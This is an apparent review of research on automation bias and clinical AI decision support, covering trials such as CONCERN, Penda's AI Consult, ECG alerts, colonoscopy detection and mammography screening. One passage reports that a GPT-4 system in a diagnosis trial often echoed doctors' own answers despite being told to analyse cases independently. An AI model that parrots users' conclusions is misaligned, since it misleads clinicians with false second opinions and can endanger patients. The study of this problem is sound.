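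Research on AI explanations in general gives designers little firm guidance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 user studies from medicine and other fields. Some found that people trusted the AI over their own judgement, while others found little sign of this. Explanations that raised users' confidence in one system increased their doubts about another. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute many of these contradictions to vague task descriptions, tasks without a realistic context and too little testing with the system's intended users.

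### Software that withholds doubtful predictions

If people cannot reliably reject wrong advice, one option is selective prediction, in which the software withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and tells the clinician that it has done so. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians and found that it restored only part of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
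|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The remaining difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, and a missed treatment may be the more harmful error for patients in respiratory failure.

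The clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Before starting, they had to tick a box confirming they understood that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Jabbour and colleagues accept that ticking the box doesn't prove they understood. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to those conditions and away from the withheld one.

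Clinicians who had used decision support before left out needed treatments only 2 points more often with AI than without it, compared with 13 points for those who had not. Experience with such software may help, but the experienced group also contained more men, more older clinicians and more fully trained physicians. The study was also too small for a firm comparison.

The filter in this experiment was also better than any real one. The researchers knew the patients' diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the filter less perfect. Hospital software would have to filter predictions without knowing the diagnoses, so it would let some wrong ones through, and clinicians might trust those more because they had passed the filter.

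### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the software's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 that they had set up for joint diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own answers, gave them to the AI, received its analysis and could then revise their answers. The system could also show where the doctor's answers and its own agreed and disagreed.

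Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the AI first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

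This is weak evidence against having doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's as a protection, because the trial contained no planted errors and the AI on its own scored close to 90%. A procedure that makes people rely more on advice that good will usually raise their scores, but it could do harm when the advice is wrong. Among the doctors who went first, seeing the AI's answer raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, or about 8%.

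Doctors who went first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI often repeated them, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A doctor who has made a mistake may therefore see it repeated in what looks like a second opinion. Everett and colleagues connect this to the known tendency of language models to agree with their users. Designers could prevent it by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until the doctor has finished.

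### Anchoring among pathologists

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. Rosbach and colleagues studied it with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a routine but difficult task. At least two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half the images. The estimates, including the wrong ones, were the actual output of a working AI system. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

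With the AI, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But small improvements in an estimate do not always matter to the patient. A common form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and below that it can miss a mutation. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also counted how often an expert's estimate moved to the AI's side of the 25% line, which happened in 67 of 560 cases. In 29 of these the change corrected the expert's mistake, and in the other 38 the expert had been right and moved to the wrong side.

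The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all the estimates made with AI, similar to the 6% to 11% in older studies. Experts could only make this error when they had been right and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases must be higher. However, tumour cell estimates vary a great deal, and some experts would have changed a correct estimate to a wrong one on a second attempt even without AI. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it cannot separate these changes from the effect of the advice.

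On average, the experts weighted their own first estimate at 0.55 and the AI's at 0.44 when making their second estimate. This does not in itself show poor judgement, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is often the best way to use them. In other research, people have usually moved only about 30% of the way towards advice. Worryingly, though, the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although less than when it was good.

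The time limit did not make harmful changes more common, but it raised the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. In the harmful cases, the average error was 19 points without the limit and 28 points with it, though each average is based on only 19 cases. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

Wrong advice can mislead people even if they don't think it came from a computer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Clinicians were less accurate after wrong advice, whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. Some of what researchers count as automation bias may therefore be a general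 difficulty in setting aside advice.

### Rejecting correct advice

Experiments on automation bias focus on people accepting wrong advice, but their results often show people rejecting correct advice too. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in about 18% of the cases where the suggestion was correct, and inexperienced radiologists did so in about 20%.

These figures allow a rough test of whether radiologists benefited from being free to reject suggestions. The suggestions were right in 28 of the last 40 cases, so accepting all of them would have made 70% of ratings correct. Given the accuracy rates above, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right in about 62% of those cases, the moderately experienced in 64% and the very experienced in 71%. Only the very experienced gained from being able to reject suggestions, and only by about one percentage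 point. They corrected nearly half of the system's errors, but made almost as many errors of their own by departing from correct suggestions. Ratings on this scale vary between radiologists, so some of these departures may have been disagreements over borderline images.

In Berger and colleagues' analysis, people rejected 66% of correct AI answers when they initially disagreed with the AI. This rate is much higher than 18% because it leaves out the many cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

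In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians ranked the answers of three AI systems to 315 cases. They failed to rank a correct answer first in only 4.6% of cases when it came from a model that could search the literature and use other tools, but in 52.9% when it came from the same model without tools. They also ranked the tool-using model first in 23.9% of the cases where it was wrong. The 52.9% probably overstates how often a physician would reject correct advice in practice, because only one answer could be ranked first. If two systems were both correct, one of them had to count as distrusted.

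People can also fail to benefit from good software without rejecting its advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. Everett and colleagues report that the model alone had a median score of 92%, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources, yet giving physicians the model did not significantly improve their scores. One proposed explanation is that the physicians lacked skill in prompting the model, since a poor prompt may not produce the correct answer.

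### Experts, familiar tasks and missing consequences

Critics can point out that the largest effects in these experiments tend to come from inexperienced people or unfamiliar tasks. In 2025, Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin images, a task close to their daily work. They relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice, and relied little on the AI overall. The 2026 pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, which cites this result, by contrast found that a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations when judging short primary care cases, even though they reported trusting these less than the correct ones.

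Wrong advice also misleads students. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment on reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points in both groups.

Expertise seems to reduce the tendency to follow wrong advice, but it does not make every expert safer with a decision-support system than without one. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on an image. The software increased the least discriminating readers' cancer detection rate by 1.6 percentage points but reduced that of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points. An average over all readers would have hidden this difference. The good readers' detection rate had more room to fall because they were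 already finding cancers that the software did not mark.

A vignette also leaves out most of what a clinician would use to catch an error. It summarises the history, examination and test results, whereas a doctor on a ward can question the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. Participants may check less carefully than they would at work, because a mistake in a vignette harms nobody. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much harm wrong advice does.

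Other features have the opposite effect, making participants more likely to notice wrong advice. Participants know that researchers are studying their decisions, and in some trials they are reminded that the AI can be wrong. They work through a few cases without a pager, a queue of patients or a night shift. Planted errors are also common, appearing in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the vignettes in Pakistan. A participant who has seen two or three may become suspicious, while a doctor who has seen correct advice for months has less reason to look for errors.

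In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainees in breast imaging, wrong AI estimates did not significantly reduce trainees' accuracy in choosing the BI-RADS category. But in 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the right category, they changed the patient's plan to match the wrong estimate. Scoring only the category would have missed most of this harm.

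Researchers have tested only some kinds of clinical work. The evidence in imaging comes from mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology slides, according to the 2026 review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, and nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions while they scan. Some newer studies come closer to practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) used a voice-based assistant during consultations with virtual patients, so the physician had to deal with the advice mid-conversation.

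Because the researchers decide who sees which advice, these experiments can show that wrong advice changes decisions even when people are free to reject it. They cannot show whether a system does more good than harm, because that depends on how often it is wrong, and the researchers set that rate. Based on the figures from the X-ray reading experiment, people would benefit overall unless the AI was wrong in almost three-quarters of cases. Based on those from the respiratory failure vignettes, they would be worse off overall once the biased model gave the advice in more than a fifth of cases. To measure the effect on patients, researchers have to test a system in real care, with the error rate it actually has.

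## Trials of decision support that clinicians are free to ignore

When researchers run trials in real care, they usually assign the software to whole wards or individual clinicians rather than to individual patients, because a clinician who learns from an alert about one patient may treat the next one differently. Most of these trials have tested software that clinicians could ignore.

### CONCERN: an icon that shows nurses' worry

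Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change enough to prove it. A nurse who notices only paler skin or slight confusion may struggle to justify calling a doctor, a problem that *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* describes.

A nurse's worry still shows in the patient's record. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives two examples. On a ward where policy requires vital signs every six hours, a nurse may check one patient every two hours. A nurse may also withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 instead of the usual 90 or so.

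The CONCERN Early Warning System looks for such patterns. Every hour, it analyses the last 24 hours of a patient's record and estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. It then shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon does not interrupt them, but they can double-click it to see which factors produced the score and how the score has changed. A doctor who has not visited the patient can therefore learn that a nurse seems worried.

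Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the icon in four hospitals in the northeastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025). They randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to give usual care, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. They excluded patients in palliative care and those who had chosen not to be resuscitated.

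In the icon group, 181 patients died, compared with 265 in the usual-care group. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.644 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778), so at any point in their stay, patients in the icon group had about a 36% lower risk of death. In absolute terms, 0.55% of patients died compared with 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

Unplanned transfers to intensive care were more common in the icon group, with 505 compared with 377 in the usual-care group (adjusted hazard ratio 1.249). This fits the intended effect, that doctors act earlier on a nurse's worry and move the patient before a crisis. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was slightly less common in the icon group, and cardiac arrests did not differ significantly. Average stays were shorter, at 6.6 days compared with 7.2. The team reports a reduction of 11.2%,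 but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to about 9%.

### Other explanations for the fall in deaths

Earlier trials had given little reason to expect such a large effect. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), patients whose records triggered an alert were 8.9 times as likely to die as other patients, so the software predicted danger well. But notifying a nurse reduced neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, the alerts went to a rapid response team instead, and 17.8% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% without the alerts. Patient Safety Solutions' *Pediatric Early Warning System Fails* (2018) describes a trial of a children's warning score in 21 hospitals. There were 1.93 deaths per 1,000 discharges with the score and 1.56 without it, a difference that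 could be due to chance.

The 36% reduction in deaths in the CONCERN trial does not cover all deaths in hospital, because the researchers classified each stay by the first event that happened in it: death, sepsis, cardiac arrest, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or discharge. If a patient developed sepsis and died a week later, the stay counted as a case of sepsis. The published counts confirm this, because the five categories add up exactly to the number of stays in each group. The 181 and 265 deaths exclude any that followed one of the other events. Those events came first in 4,172 stays, and many of the hospitals' deaths probably occurred in that group, so the reduction in all deaths could be larger or smaller than 36%.

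This rule could also have removed some deaths from the count. If the icon prompted a transfer to intensive care and the patient died there, the stay counted as a transfer. But the rule probably doesn't explain the whole result. After adjustment, the icon group had about 100 fewer deaths than expected and about 100 more transfers, so nearly every additional transferred patient would have had to die for the rule to account for the difference.

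*Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers* followed 1,013 stays with unplanned transfers. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page reports that fewer of the patients transferred from units with the system's icon died in hospital. This is reassuring, but the death rate among transferred patients would also fall if the icon saved nobody and only led doctors to transfer patients who were less ill.

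Patients in the usual-care group had more long-term illness, averaging 3.51 on a standard index compared with 3.11 in the icon group, and the usual-care group included more intensive care units (12 compared with nine). The researchers adjusted for both differences, but with only 74 units in the trial, adjustment may not remove every difference between the patients.

Patients also often moved between units. The researchers attributed each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, so some patients in the usual-care count had earlier stayed on a unit with the icon. This mixing would usually make a real benefit look smaller, but it could make the benefit look larger if sicker patients tended to move to usual-care units.

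Along with the icon, staff received training, pocket cards and posters, which may have produced some of the benefit by reminding them to watch for deterioration. The trial did not record which icons prompted a decision and which staff ignored, so it cannot show whether the freedom to ignore them helped or harmed patients.

### Has anyone replicated CONCERN?

Researchers have replicated the prediction but not the fall in deaths. Columbia University reports that an independent team applied the prediction method to records from 208 American hospitals and found that it still predicted deterioration. The CONCERN team's current study of the system covers five health systems and is due to run until January 2027. It is observational, so it will not provide a second randomised comparison.

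In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who did not work on the trial, says that differences in charting habits between hospitals, units and nurses on the same unit could be a difficulty. On a busy shift, a nurse may take every measurement on time but enter them hours later, so the icon might stay green during the shifts when patients most need attention. Nurses may also change how they chart once they know that it affects the icon. For this reason, the original plan allowed for a new version of the model every three months, but an interim check found no need for one.

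### AI Consult: from a button to a traffic light

CONCERN gives one kind of warning about patients already in hospital, while AI Consult comments on almost any decision in an ordinary clinic visit. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult for its clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of training and an internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's development.

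Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. A clinician who wanted advice clicked a button, chose a topic and received comments from a large language model. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. However, clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often did not act on advice that was correct and useful.

In the second version, introduced in January 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o automatically checks the notes in the background when the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up alert marks a serious concern and acts as a soft stop, meaning the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but need not change anything.

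Setting the threshold for a red alert took repeated testing. Early versions showed red whenever the patient's history was incomplete, and clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to avoid these alerts. They also ran a new check on a half-written note when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, which could produce another one. Penda fixed both problems to limit alert fatigue.

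Penda gave the AI Consult tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who did not know about the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%.

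These error rates depend on a strict and rather unreliable standard, since two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several OpenAI employees helped write it. Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not report significantly better results. After about a week, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

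### Coaching, unheeded alerts and two deaths

AI Consult changed little at first. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, and managers began coaching clinicians and showing each one how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

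The estimated reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% in the main period. Clinicians could still dismiss any alert, but their managers now knew how often they left a red warning unresolved. The published result came from the software and supervision together, so a clinic that installed only the software might see a smaller effect.

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in their group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which would be the opposite of deskilling. The clinicians may have become better at medicine, or only at writing notes that pass the software's checks. Testing their work without the tool would help distinguish the two.

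Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and two involved deaths. One patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. The software ran in the background and produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but these were hidden from the clinician. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. It produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and Penda had not begun to record acknowledgements.

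The reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if a clinician had seen and followed the alerts. In three other cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received a medicine she should not have had. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. Twelve reports are too few to estimate how often patients die because alerts are missed or ignored. A reviewer who knows that a patient died may also overestimate how clear the warning would have seemed beforehand.

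### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more independent trial of the background version at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level or emergency care, a missed diagnosis, and death. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

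Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The unadjusted odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio about 1.08). After adjustment, the odds were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The likeliest reason for the change of direction is that the groups saw patients in different clinics. The researchers randomised clinical officers without balancing the groups within each clinic, and some clinics ended up very uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, because their patients are sicker or less able to afford medicines, the group with more patients there will look worse. An invented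 example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 16 of 1,600 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) |

In this example, patients at both clinics do better with AI, but the combined figures suggest the opposite because half of the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients. The trial's statistical model allows for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, and its estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics. However, the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the agreement between clinics is weaker evidence than it seems.

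The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is imprecise. The researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, a large effect to expect from software that gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

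### Why better notes need not mean better outcomes

AI Consult improved the notes. Doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and those with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the record.

Part of this improvement may exist only in the notes. The software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so a reviewer could see a more thorough plan even if the patient received much the same care. When the researchers examined some conditions separately, they found little change in care. Clinicians with the tool did not significantly improve at using antibiotics for fever, treating high blood pressure or diagnosing malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest improvements.

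Real improvements in care may also have little effect within two weeks. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician writes, and those who don't may have been unable to buy the medicine or have a disease that no treatment cures quickly. Other benefits take longer to appear. A clinical officer at Penda told Michigan Public that a yellow warning about a baby's fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that she thinks she would have missed. If she had diagnosed a cold and sent him home, he might still have been counted as a success after two follow-up calls in 14 days.

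Patients' later behaviour can make poor care look better than good care. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that people go elsewhere when they don't receive the medicine they expected. A tool that discouraged needless antibiotics could therefore make a clinic look worse by this measure.

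### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The reviewing doctors in the randomised trial also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

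Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they followed at least part of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. A clinician might, for example, have added a recommended blood test but kept an unnecessary antibiotic. A simple count of overrides would miss these cases or group them with complete rejections.

The outright rejections probably corrected few errors. Even if clinicians had rejected all 42 pieces of unsafe advice, they would also have rejected at least 190 that the reviewers considered neutral or safe. Under the earlier formula, review on this scale makes decisions less accurate unless the advice is wrong far more often than these reviewers found.

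Safe advice is not always necessary, though, and rejecting a needless test does not harm the patient. The reviewers also worked from records, so they may not have known that a patient had refused a test or could not pay for a medicine. Some of the decisions they considered unjustified may therefore have been sensible. Unlike the coaching period in the earlier study, the trial gave clinicians no extra incentives to follow the advice, which may be one reason so few followed it fully.

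### Alerts about the heart and the kidneys

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a trial of 15,965 patients in Taiwan. An AI model used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. When the risk was high, the software warned doctors in the intervention group. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group's patients died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

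Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the hazard ratio was 0.69. A benefit concentrated in this group makes sense because an alert can save only patients who trigger it. However, the overall result only just reached statistical significance, and a general warning of death does not identify what is wrong. In ARISE, another Taiwanese trial published in 2024, the AI screened for one treatable emergency, a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. The median time from arrival to reopening the artery fell from 96 minutes to 82. ARISE shows more clearly how an ECG alert can change care, although it measured time to treatment instead of survival.

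*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson et al., 2021) tested pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, at six American hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% in the usual-care group.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the usual-care group. The difference was statistically significant, but these hospitals contributed only 765 of the 6,030 patients, and a result from a small part of a trial can easily be due to chance. The researchers could not explain the difference. The alert may have led doctors without a kidney specialist nearby to give unsuitable treatment, such as too much intravenous fluid. Even a correct alert that doctors are free to dismiss may therefore do harm by prompting a bad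 decision.

The same research group then tested advice that was better targeted to each patient, but it did not significantly improve patients' results in two trials. In the first, published in 2023, the alert named a medicine the patient was taking that might harm the kidneys. Doctors stopped such medicines within a day for 61% of patients, compared with 56% without the alert. The share of patients who got worse, needed dialysis or died was 23% with the alert and 25% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a 2024 trial, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each patient and sent individual recommendations. Clinicians carried out only about a third of the recommendations within a day. The rates of poor outcomes were 19.8% in the group that received recommendations and 18.4% in the other, which was not a significant difference.

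### Finding cancers and polyps that people overlook

Image-reading software addresses perceptual lapses more directly, because it marks something that is already on the screen. MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, tested AI in breast screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores and, on suspicious images, marks showing where to look. They still decided which women to call back.

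Earlier results showed that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% less reading. But finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness. For the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

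This difference could be due to chance, but it showed that AI-supported reading was not worse than double reading by the margin the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. However, MASAI used the software both to help radiologists read mammograms and to determine how many radiologists read each one, so the result reflects the two changes together. A radiologist reading alone could not demand a second reader simply by rejecting the software's score.

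In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, some of which could become cancer. AI draws a box around a possible polyp on the live video, and the doctor decides whether it is real. Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Miss Rate of Colorectal Neoplasia*, had patients examined twice on the same day, once with AI and once without. The first examination missed 15.5% of the precancerous or cancerous growths that the two examinations found in total when it used AI, and 32.4% when it did not.

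*Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan and colleagues, 2023) combined 21 randomised trials with more than 18,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, the most common kind of precancerous polyp, in 44.0% of patients with AI and 35.9% without it. They did not find significantly more advanced growths, which are the most likely to become cancer, and they removed more harmless polyps. The trials did not measure whether fewer people later developed cancer, so experts disagree about whether hospitals should use the software routinely. In 2025, a guideline panel writing in the *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against it, while the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way.

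### Do endoscopists lose skill?

Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills, and cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for some colonoscopies. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

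The doctors showed the pattern that Bainbridge predicted while doing their usual work. It appeared within three months, so they may have become less watchful because they had got used to a box appearing around each polyp, rather than lost skill in the ordinary sense.

The study was observational, however, and researchers who commented on it pointed to other possible explanations. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI switched on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with the 28.4% found at the same centres without AI in the first period. Deskilling cannot easily explain that drop, since AI raised detection in the randomised trials, so something else had probably changed too.

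The study and the objections to it leave the question open. A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year, then compare the two groups with the AI switched off.

### What separates the trials that helped

In the trials with the clearest benefits, clinicians had an effective response. An endoscopist can remove a polyp within minutes, and a cardiologist can reopen a blocked artery. No drug reliably reverses acute kidney injury, and two kinds of more specific advice did not significantly improve patients' outcomes. A warning about general deterioration falls between these cases, because the doctor must first find out what is wrong.

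It may also matter whether an alert tells clinicians something new. A kidney alert repeats a blood result the doctor could already see, while the CONCERN icon shows doctors a nurse's worry they might not have known about, and the ECG model detects patterns that people cannot read. But the deterioration alert in the 2013 trial also identified patients at high risk, and those patients did no better. That alert went to a nurse, who may have needed to persuade a doctor to act, whereas the whole team saw the CONCERN icon. Sending alerts to a rapid response team did not solve the problem either, although that trial had only 571 patients and could have missed a moderate benefit.

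Whether a system interrupted clinicians does not distinguish the successful trials from the unsuccessful ones. Trials reported fewer deaths with both CONCERN, which did not interrupt clinicians, and the ECG warnings, which went straight to doctors. The kidney alert and AI Consult both used pop-ups, but the kidney alert had no overall benefit, while AI Consult reduced errors in the first study.

Some of the apparent differences between the trials come from the choice of outcome. Software that marks polyps can improve detection by succeeding at only the first few steps, while software must succeed at every step to save lives. The colonoscopy trials would have found no effect on deaths over 14 days, and the AI Consult trial would have been a success if it had measured only whether notes improved.

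The trials are weaker evidence for the value of context than their results might suggest, because they compared context-aware software with usual care rather than with a simpler version that gave everyone the same warning. CONCERN's benefit may have come from using nurses' charting patterns, or from showing the whole team a coloured icon. A trial could separate these effects by giving some wards the CONCERN icon and others an identical icon based only on vital signs.

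## Trials of alerts that are hard or impossible to reject

When clinicians dismiss useful alerts, designers can make the alerts harder to dismiss. They can require the user to acknowledge the message (as AI Consult's red alerts did), write a reason that colleagues will see, or get someone else's permission. Stricter requirements should make people heed more of the true alerts, but they also make each false alert more harmful.

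### The Philadelphia trial of a near hard stop

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens its effect, so patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned doctors who ordered the two together, but some doctors still prescribed both. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested whether blocking these orders would work better.

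The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to the block or to the usual phone call. Nearly all were resident doctors. The block appeared when a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once. According to Strom and Schinnar (2011) in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, the clinician could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by stating in the alert window that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Because stating this reason required nobody's approval, the researchers called the block a "nearly hard stop". Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts.

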